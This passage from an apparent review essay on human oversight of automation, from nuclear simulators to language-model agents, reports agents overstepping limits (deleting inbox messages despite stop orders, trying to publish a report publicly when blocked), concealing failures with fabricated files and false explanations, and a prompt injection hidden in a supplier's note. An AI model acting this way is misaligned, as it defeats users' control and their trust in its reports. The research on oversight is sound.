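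Fourteen of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect among expert operators in a full nuclear plant simulator. They had already argued that complex technical systems differ in kind from simple ones, which would make it risky to extend laboratory trends to the complex systems.

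In Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment, a computerised procedure system helped crews test the plant's pressure relief system. The crews worked manually or with one of three degrees of automation. At some point a valve failed to close, as at Three Mile Island. More automation did not make the crews significantly worse at dealing with the valve, and it improved their scores on a new measure of awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

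Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation fails. In the experiment, the valve failed but the procedure system kept working. A working aid might well help a crew handle a faulty valve.

They also questioned the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment had no measure of routine performance, and eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a real difference. The operators did report more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation when asked directly.

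The reply is right about the valve, which limits what the experiment can show about the lumberjack effect. But operators supervising autonomous systems often have to handle an equipment fault while the software is still running, and the result is mildly encouraging for that case. The appeal to the operators' ratings is weaker, because people are poor judges of what they have missed. Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis lacked experiments with real operators in complex settings and regard the question as open.

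### Displays that show the software's reasons

If passive monitoring reduces operators' awareness, a more informative display might restore it. Many experiments have tested this with the three levels of the SAT model, by adding the software's reasons to a basic display, and then its predictions or uncertainty.

The best-known experiment is by Joseph Mercado and colleagues, published as *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants directed several unmanned vehicles on military missions. For each mission, a software agent proposed Plan A as its first choice and Plan B as its second. Plan A was wrong in three out of eight missions because the agent had not accounted for intelligence reports or the commander's intent, both of which the participant knew about.

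*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) gives the rates at which participants accepted good plans and rejected bad ones. The last column combines these rates in the proportions used in the experiment.

| What the display showed | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plans | 76% | 55% | 68% |
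| The plans and the agent's reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| The plans, the reasons and the uncertainties | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Participants with the basic display did only slightly better than the 62.5% they would have scored by always accepting Plan A. The reasons helped participants both to accept good plans and to reject bad ones. The uncertainties, such as a note that fog might affect a vehicle's speed, helped mainly with rejecting bad plans. Participants did not reject more good plans, so the display had not simply made them more suspicious. Response times and workload did not change.

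Later results are less favourable. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave 131 students a similar task with 200 missions each. For each mission, the student chose between two vehicles by comparing their arrival times, fuel use and how easily an enemy could detect them. Rain and other conditions could change these figures. A program called the Recommender proposed one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. The fuller display showed how the program had calculated each figure.

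With this display, students accepted good advice 91% of the time instead of 86%. They rejected bad advice about as often, 73% of the time compared with 72%. They also decided about a second faster and rated their workload slightly lower.

The students had chosen correctly about 83% of the time in 20 practice missions without advice. Based on the rates above, they chose correctly on about 83% of missions with the basic display and 87% with the fuller one. The basic display saved time but hardly improved the decisions, though the comparison is rough because the students were still learning during practice.

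The two experiments differed in where the errors came from. Mercado's participants had relevant information that the agent had not used, and the reasons on the display could show them this omission. Tatasciore's students had to find a mistake in the program's calculation, such as a missing rain symbol or a wrong number. This difference may be why the display helped people reject bad plans in one experiment but not the other, though nobody has compared the two kinds of error directly.

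More information does not always help operators. Julia Wright and colleagues had people guide a convoy with advice from a software agent. When the agent gave its reasons for changing the route, people accepted fewer bad suggestions. When it also said how old its information was, they accepted about as many as people who saw no reasons. In a route-planning experiment by the same group, adding predictions to the reasons led people to use more fuel. Stowers and colleagues, who used a task much like Mercado's, found that people accepted good plans most often when they saw all the information, but rated that display the least usable. Bhaskara points out that Stowers and colleagues did not report the statistics needed to tell whether these differences were real.

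### Effects on awareness and workload

Only one of the five studies in Bhaskara's review measured situation awareness. In that study, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, Anthony Selkowitz and colleagues had people follow a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers, and paused the simulation to ask them SAGAT-style questions. People understood the robot's reasons and predicted its future state better when the display showed the robot's predictions as well as its reasons. Adding the robot's uncertainty brought no further improvement. The display made no difference to how well people knew the robot's current state.

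The wider review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers 17 studies, nine of which measured awareness. Some of the nine found an improvement and others no effect, but none found that transparency reduced awareness. Workload rose in only two of the 17. In one of these, people looked at the display for longer, and in the other they had more text to read. These results give little support to the fear that extra information will overload operators, at least for displays that researchers have designed with care.

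Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other members of the public rather than working operators, and the number of participants ranged from 10 to 176.

Skraaning and Jamieson's three experiments on licensed nuclear operators, which van de Merwe and colleagues summarise, are the main exception. In the first two, the control room showed what the automation was doing to individual components, partly by marking its activity beside them on the plant displays. Operators responded faster to faults, detected more abnormal readings and reported less workload. Their self-rated awareness improved only in the second experiment, when spoken messages included the reason for an equipment failure as well as what had failed. Messages without the reason did not have this effect.

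In the third experiment, a software agent ran the whole plant through a start-up, and extra screens showed the agent's past and current actions. The screens did not improve the operators' awareness or results, and operators who had them detected fewer abnormal readings. The most likely reason is that operators watching the agent had less time to watch the plant, but the experiment cannot confirm this because it also differed from the other two in how much the automation did. If this explanation is right, designers should display the automation's activity where operators already look.

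In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. According to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance but not their workload.

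### Problems that change over time

In nearly all the experiments with the SAT model, each trial presented a fixed situation that did not depend on the previous trial. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, who helped conduct this research, acknowledge the limitation in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (2019). Operators in these experiments never had to deal with the results of an earlier intervention, and the software never dropped a plan while they were reading about it.

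Spaceflight research has begun to use more realistic problems. Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task*, use a simulator in which the situation keeps changing. They compare how different types of explanation affect people's performance, workload, trust and situation awareness, and which types people prefer. Measuring all five matters because the explanation people like best may not help them most.

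*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* studies people diagnosing spacecraft faults with advice from an AI system. They did worse on every measure, including task performance and confidence, when the evidence left the cause unclear. More detailed explanations were especially helpful in those cases. This makes sense because an operator has little need to know how the software reached its conclusion when the evidence points clearly to one fault.

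### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or wait for it, instead of checking the evidence. It leads people to accept wrong advice and overlook problems the automation has not reported. It is an alternative explanation for failures that look like poor awareness, because a person may have all the necessary information on the screen, or even know it already, and still defer to the automation.

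Tatasciore's experiment shows how the bias can offset the benefit of a better display. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell good advice from bad from their general readiness to agree. If H is the share of good advice that a person accepts, F is the share of bad advice that they accept, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

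c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

With the fuller display, the students' average d′, a measure of how well they could tell good advice from bad, rose from 1.81 to 2.15. But c fell from −0.25 to −0.39, which means they also became more inclined to agree with the advice, and this cancelled the gain in rejecting bad advice.

The fuller display contained evidence of every error. If the Recommender had overlooked rain, for example, the rain symbol was missing from its graph but still visible on the map. Students still accepted more than a quarter of the bad advice. Tatasciore and colleagues mention other research in which a more transparent display made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

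About half the students also saw a label showing the program's confidence in each recommendation. Half the recommendations were labeled "highly" confident, and 90% of those were right. The rest were labeled "somewhat" confident, and 60% of those were right. Students rejected 74% of the bad advice with the lower label and only 64% of the bad advice with the higher one. Overall, the labels did not improve their decisions. An earlier study by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter found a related problem among pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Many said they always rejected low-confidence advice, even though it was sometimes right.

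Agreeing with highly confident advice may not be a mistake. A student who accepted all of it without checking would have been right 90% of the time, and students whose fuller display let them check it were also right about 90% of the time. In this experiment a wrong acceptance was no worse than a wrong rejection, so checking gained them almost nothing. What looks like bias can therefore be a sensible use of limited attention when the rare error does little harm. The same habit would be dangerous for an operator whose software occasionally recommends something catastrophic.

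*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* found that showing people the reasons for a program's advice helped them reject bad advice when they knew the program was often wrong. The reasons didn't help when experience had taught people that the program was usually right, perhaps because they did not examine the reasons closely.

Manzey and colleagues examined why people follow wrong advice. Their life-support aid gave a series of correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, which operators could detect by checking the system's readings. The researchers distinguished three reasons for accepting it. Some operators did not check all the relevant readings. Others checked them but did not take in what they showed. A third group noticed that the readings contradicted the diagnosis but discounted the contradiction.

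Each reason calls for a different remedy. Displaying the relevant reading next to the recommendation may help an operator who would not otherwise check it. An operator who looks at the reading without taking it in has a comprehension problem, which SAGAT could detect. An operator who discounts the contradiction already knows the relevant fact, so better situation awareness will not help. Manzey and colleagues found that people changed their behaviour more after experiencing a failure of the aid than after experiencing its successes, which suggests that training should include some wrong advice.

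### Do the experiments test interventions?

Many of these experiments measure trust, usability or comprehension, which are at best indirect evidence of how well people intervene. Of the 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, six only asked people to monitor the automation. Another six asked people to judge proposals, which is a limited form of intervention. Only five let people take over or otherwise step in, and these included tasks as simple as putting a robot back on its track.

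The five studies in which people could intervene produced some evidence that informed operators act more effectively. Some of it came from the nuclear control room. In addition, operators of unmanned aircraft started to avoid hazards sooner and found more of the items they were searching for when the aircraft gave them more information about its condition and flight path.

Choosing between two proposals also makes rejection easier. When Plan A was wrong in Mercado's or Tatasciore's experiment, Plan B was right, so a participant who spotted the error already knew what to do instead. These experiments therefore cannot produce the case that Chen and colleagues described, in which someone rightly overrides the automation and then makes the wrong adjustment. The operator of the survey vehicle is not shown an alternative plan and, after deciding that the vehicle should not continue, still has to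 choose between pausing it, moving the waypoint, correcting its position and aborting.

None of the measures that van de Merwe and colleagues list is designed to test whether operators can predict what an intervention will do. Selkowitz's questions about the future come closest, but they concerned what the robot would do if left alone. Bhaskara found that the earlier studies had not tested people's mental models. The experiments therefore support the claim that situation awareness can improve some decisions, but the case for the value of a good model of what an intervention will do still rests mostly on accidents and examples.

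Researchers could test this with a small change to SAGAT. They would pause the simulation while the survey vehicle was stalled and ask the operator the usual questions about its state. They would then ask the operator to predict the battery level, position and finished work half an hour later for each of three options: waiting, moving the waypoint or aborting. The simulator could run all three from the saved state to score the predictions. The operator would then choose one. If operators with equal situation awareness chose better when their predictions were more accurate, the ability to predict the effects of an intervention would be worth measuring separately.

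## Intervening in AI agents that work on computers

A test of that kind would be easiest to run on a system that exists only as software, because testers can save its state and try each option with little effort. Language-model agents are such systems. They use a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, to carry out tasks on a computer, such as fixing a program, booking a trip or reorganising a database. The user who sets the task is usually also the operator.

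An agent works in a loop. The model receives the user's request as text, along with standing instructions and a list of tools, which might let it read a file, run a command or click on a web page. It generates reasoning and a request to use one of the tools. An ordinary program runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model generates its next request from the longer text. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or a question, or the user interrupts.

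That text is most of the information the agent has, and on a long job the model can lose track of what is in it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. One said that an agent would make an important technical decision in one part of a project, then forget it hours later and decide differently. Most stretches of work are much shorter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, works for a median of about 45 seconds between starting and next stopping. By January 2026, the longest one in a thousand stretches lasted over 45 minutes, nearly twice as long as three months earlier.

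### The user's controls

| Control | What it changes | What the user should know first |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or refuse an action | Whether the next step happens | What the step would complete, given the earlier ones |
| Interrupt | Whether the loop continues | What is half done, and which commands will keep running |
| Edit the plan | The list of steps that the model reads before it acts | How the steps depend on each other, and whether the agent is following them |
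| Restate the goal | The request that the model works from | How the agent understood the old request, and what it has already done about it |
| Withdraw a permission | The tools and data that the agent can reach | What the agent might try instead |
| Undo changes | The files or records that the agent altered | Which changes are reversible, and who has used the results since |

Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft, gives users several ways to intervene. According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), users can edit the plan before the agent starts and take over the web browser at any time, and the agent must get approval for irreversible actions.

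The program around the model can enforce a refusal, an interruption or a permission regardless of what text the model generates. A revised plan or a restated goal only changes what the model reads, and the model may not follow it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and did not stop when she told it to. Cutting off its access to the inbox would have stopped the deletions.

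An agent that cannot do something one way may try another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt. A user who withdraws access to the drive should therefore consider where else the agent could send the report.

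Restating the goal partway through a task can also fail. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found that giving an agent the right information mid-task did not get it back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

### A half-finished database migration

Suppose the owner of an online shop wants to store prices in cents instead of dollars, so that a kettle's price changes from 19.99 to 1999. An agent writes a script that multiplies every price by 100. When the script finishes, a new version of the website that expects cents will go live. The script converts the shop's 600,000 products in 60 batches of 10,000, at 20 seconds a batch. The shop is closed for the 20 minutes this takes.

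Ten minutes in, the owner looks at the agent's log, sees a kettle at 1999, assumes the agent is ruining the price list, and interrupts it. Half the prices are now wrong on either version of the website. The old version would sell the converted kettles for $1,999, and the new one would sell the unconverted ones for 20 cents. Restarting the script would multiply the converted prices by 100 again. Restoring last night's backup would take two hours and lose the morning's orders. If the owner had done nothing, the shop would have reopened ten minutes later with the right prices.

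The interruption would have been harmless if the script had made all its changes in one transaction, which is a group of changes that a database either completes or cancels as a whole. It would have cost only a few minutes if the script had kept a record of finished batches, because it could then have resumed at batch 31. And it would have been the right decision if the script had been multiplying by 1,000. Before interrupting, the owner would need to see:

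- what the script is supposed to do, with a few prices from before and after
- whether the changes form a single transaction
- how many batches are finished, and whether the script can resume
- which version of the website is live, and whether any other program is reading the prices
- how old the backup is, how long it takes to restore, and what it would lose
- what the interrupt button stops, since a command that has already reached the database may keep running without the agent.

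The before-and-after prices would have corrected the owner's understanding of the situation. Most of the other items concern what stopping would do. An approval prompt that shows only the command contains hardly any of this information, and once the script is running, the owner has little time to look it up. The owner should ask for it before the first batch, while they can still refuse without harm. A primer from the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, makes the general point that intervention is meaningful only when users know enough, see enough and have enough control to act before small divergences become serious failures.

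### Differences from vehicles and spacecraft

The most obvious difference is speed. The survey vehicle moves slowly enough that its operator can usually act between status messages. An agent can delete thousands of files with one command, and the user may not find out until they are gone. However, a user can often copy a database before the agent changes it, which is impossible with a stretch of seabed. The shop owner could have had the agent convert a copy first, stopped it halfway on purpose and seen the result. This works only for changes that stay inside the copy, because an email sent to a customer during the test can't be undone.

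One person may also have several agents running while doing something else. In the first of three small studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI on three tasks at once. Excluding runs that hit the time limit or a technical fault, one of nine attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did five of ten to collect recipes and ten of twelve to compare aquarium ticket prices. Participants liked the idea of leaving the agent to work and coming back later, but found its record of steps too long and repetitive to catch up on.

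An agent's plan is a weaker guide to what it will do than a spacecraft's plan. Changing the plan on Deep Space 1 changed what the spacecraft would do, but an agent's plan is plain text that the model may drift from. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents spent six days on each of two unpublished research questions. They did all the engineering without help, but drifting from their instructions was one of their recurring failures. Yet the developers in the interview study relied heavily on plans when they reviewed finished work, treating a good plan as evidence that the agent had followed it.

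Much of what a user knows about an agent's work also comes from the agent. In the pizza task, one agent's log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent's explanations of its actions were wrong about 10% of the time, and so confident that the user did not find out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents that could not complete a task concealed the failure, for example by fabricating files.

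An operator can learn to recognise a crude false report, such as a frozen position estimate on the survey vehicle. An agent's false report is harder to recognise because it is fluent and fits the task. The user therefore needs evidence that the agent did not write, such as the cart itself or a list of changed files from the version-control system. Test results may not be independent evidence, because the agent may have written the tests. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, points out that a passing test is evidence only about the behaviour it exercises.

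### How people supervise agents in practice

Claude Code users supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

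That is plausible, though people who keep using a product for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. Users also have more opportunities to interrupt an agent that never stops for approval. They interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude sorted the reasons, and the figures do not show how often an interruption improved the result.

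The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 rarely watched their agents work. Instead, they wrote standing instructions, listed forbidden actions, drafted plans with the agent and split large jobs into small ones beforehand, then reviewed the code afterwards. Keeping jobs small made it fairly safe not to watch. Reviewing was hard because the developers had only a superficial understanding of code they had not written. One spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, so other workplaces may differ.

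If people supervise agents mainly through plans, it matters whether editing a plan helps, and the evidence so far is mixed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that studies of three systems that let people work alongside an agent, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, found better performance than from agents working alone. That comparison covers everything the person contributed, including taking over the browser, so it does not isolate the effect of editing the plan. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite He and colleagues, who found that involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. This is consistent with the problem of treating plans as evidence of what an agent did, since a person who has helped to write a sensible plan may be more inclined to assume that the agent carried it out.

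Their later studies suggest the same. In the second, 12 people used three different summaries of the agent's work to judge whether its finished answers were correct. Participants found the most errors with a list of the task's requirements and how the agent had dealt with them, and the fewest with a flowchart of the process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often justified it by saying that the agent's process was reasonable.

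The third study tested a new display that set out the requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 participants found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. These figures are rough because the sample was so small, but they suggest that a display can make supervision quicker and more comfortable without making it more accurate.

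### Whether agents weaken their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents damage the abilities that human oversight depends on, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer." They say somebody has to supervise agents while they run, because nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance and reviewing the output misses many errors. The supervisor is normally the user, who is also trying to get work done. Approval requests arrive faster than the user can think about them, so the user stops reading them. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that would have kept the user's skills fresh. This is Bainbridge's irony applied to office work.

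AI agents pose a danger that the process plants Bainbridge described did not. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate models. A tired reviewer approves reports that sound confident and are easy to skim, so training on those approvals could make agents' reports more confident and easier to skim. Reviewers would then check them even less closely.

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both developers and employers. Developers could build interfaces that ask users to record their own judgment before seeing the agent's. Employers could plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, enforce breaks, and have staff regularly do the work without AI. They could also make sure that the person who approves an action does not benefit if it goes ahead. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking how carefully people review is a form of workplace surveillance,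 and that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned when to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often several steps into a plan. Others expect better explanations to solve the problem, but Mitchell and colleagues respond that explanations depend on the same attention that is failing, and can be wrong. A third objection is that well-aligned AI will not need supervision. They answer that nobody has demonstrated such systems and that safety rules require oversight now.

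The argument about fatigue is better supported than the one about lasting loss of skill. In an experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline happened within one session, so a break might reverse it. For long-term decline, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on self-reports and on studies of other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot. They describe the training loop as a possibility and do not claim to have observed it. The higher interruption rate among experienced Claude Code users also counts somewhat against the simplest version of the argument, although frequent interruptions are not necessarily good ones.

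Dykstra, writing in October 2026 about software security, assumes that nobody will fully understand these systems and asks how to make partial understanding accountable. The paper sets six conditions: a bounded scope with stated assumptions, evidence that people can inspect, someone responsible, visible unknowns, a way to act on what is known, and upkeep as the system changes. One of its design principles is to keep human intervention possible and maintain "residual unknown registers", which record what people still do not understand.

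For the price migration, an entry in such a register might state that nobody has checked whether the accounting software reads the price table, and name the person who accepted that risk. The owner would then know that either interrupting or finishing the migration could affect the accounts in ways nobody has examined. An ordinary log would not show this because it records only what happened. However, people can register only the unknowns they have thought of, and the proposal is conceptual, with worked examples but no trial.

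### Reviewing every action or setting limits in advance

Many developers think that approving each action is the wrong way to supervise an agent. Anthropic holds that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), a system for supervising coding agents, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer's attention is limited, so sending too many approval requests to a reviewer who is getting tired can reduce safety. An attacker could even flood the reviewer with requests.

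Anthropic's experiment is the largest test of ordinary approval prompts. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and swapped one permission prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which a separate automated check reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

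Testers working in an artificial environment had less to lose than people working on their own files. The comparison also used only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often the check would block harmless ones. In everyday use, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Some of that difference must be because most single commands are harmless and most plans involve real choices, but it also suggests that people still pay attention when there is something to decide. Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users in August 2026, but still advised them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which would include the price migration.

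One problem with approval prompts is that they show so little. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the filename looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the prompt that the file contains raw invoices.

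Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 such requests each, half of them unsafe, with one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
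| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last step, which stated for example that the attachment contained material from the raw invoices, may have helped further, but the 95% interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero. This is one of the few experiments in which people saw what their decision would do. However, they saw only the effect of approving, and refusing can also do damage, as it would halfway through the price migration.

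The fuller prompts took about twice as long. At 33 seconds each, 50 approvals would take nearly half an hour. Real users would also see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did, which would make it harder to stay alert. Users can realistically review only a few actions carefully, so the rest have to be handled some other way.

Setting rules in advance worked badly in Yan's experiment. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided whether to approve each action, and another saw only the actions that an automated reviewer passed on to them. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things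 and reading private data.

People who reviewed every action blocked about 60% of the seven unwanted actions, compared with 54% of those with the automated reviewer and 40% of those with rules. The rules failed mainly because people rarely used them to decide in advance, and 114 of the 140 rules were "ask". When asked, participants in the rules group approved 67% of the unwanted actions, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action. At the lower approval rate, they would have blocked about 61%, close to that group's result. Perhaps setting rules made them feel that the dangerous actions had already been filtered out, but the experiment cannot confirm this. Some participants also joined the rules group later, without random assignment.

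"Never" rules blocked 31 unwanted actions without anyone having to be alert, which supports setting firm limits with few exceptions. The programmer Willison (2026) agrees with Anthropic that constant approval fails, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and wants more independent tests. He would rather run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do serious harm. This limit doesn't depend on a human or automated reviewer recognising a bad command. However, it makes the agent less useful, since a shop owner who wants the prices converted has to give the agent access to them.

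### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law requires human oversight for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. Ordinary coding agents are not usually in this class. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the system's output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to intervene or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

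The 2024 text of the Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest for most listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The current consolidated text of the Act gives the date that applies, which may differ from the one in the original.

The article covers both kinds of knowledge an operator needs, since a person cannot sensibly override a system without some idea of what the override will do. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind barely address whether overseers can realistically meet them at each decision. The stop button raises a more practical difficulty for software agents, because its designer must ensure that a safe state exists whenever someone might press it. The price migration would have needed a single transaction, or a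 script that could finish its batch, record its place and keep the shop closed until it resumed.
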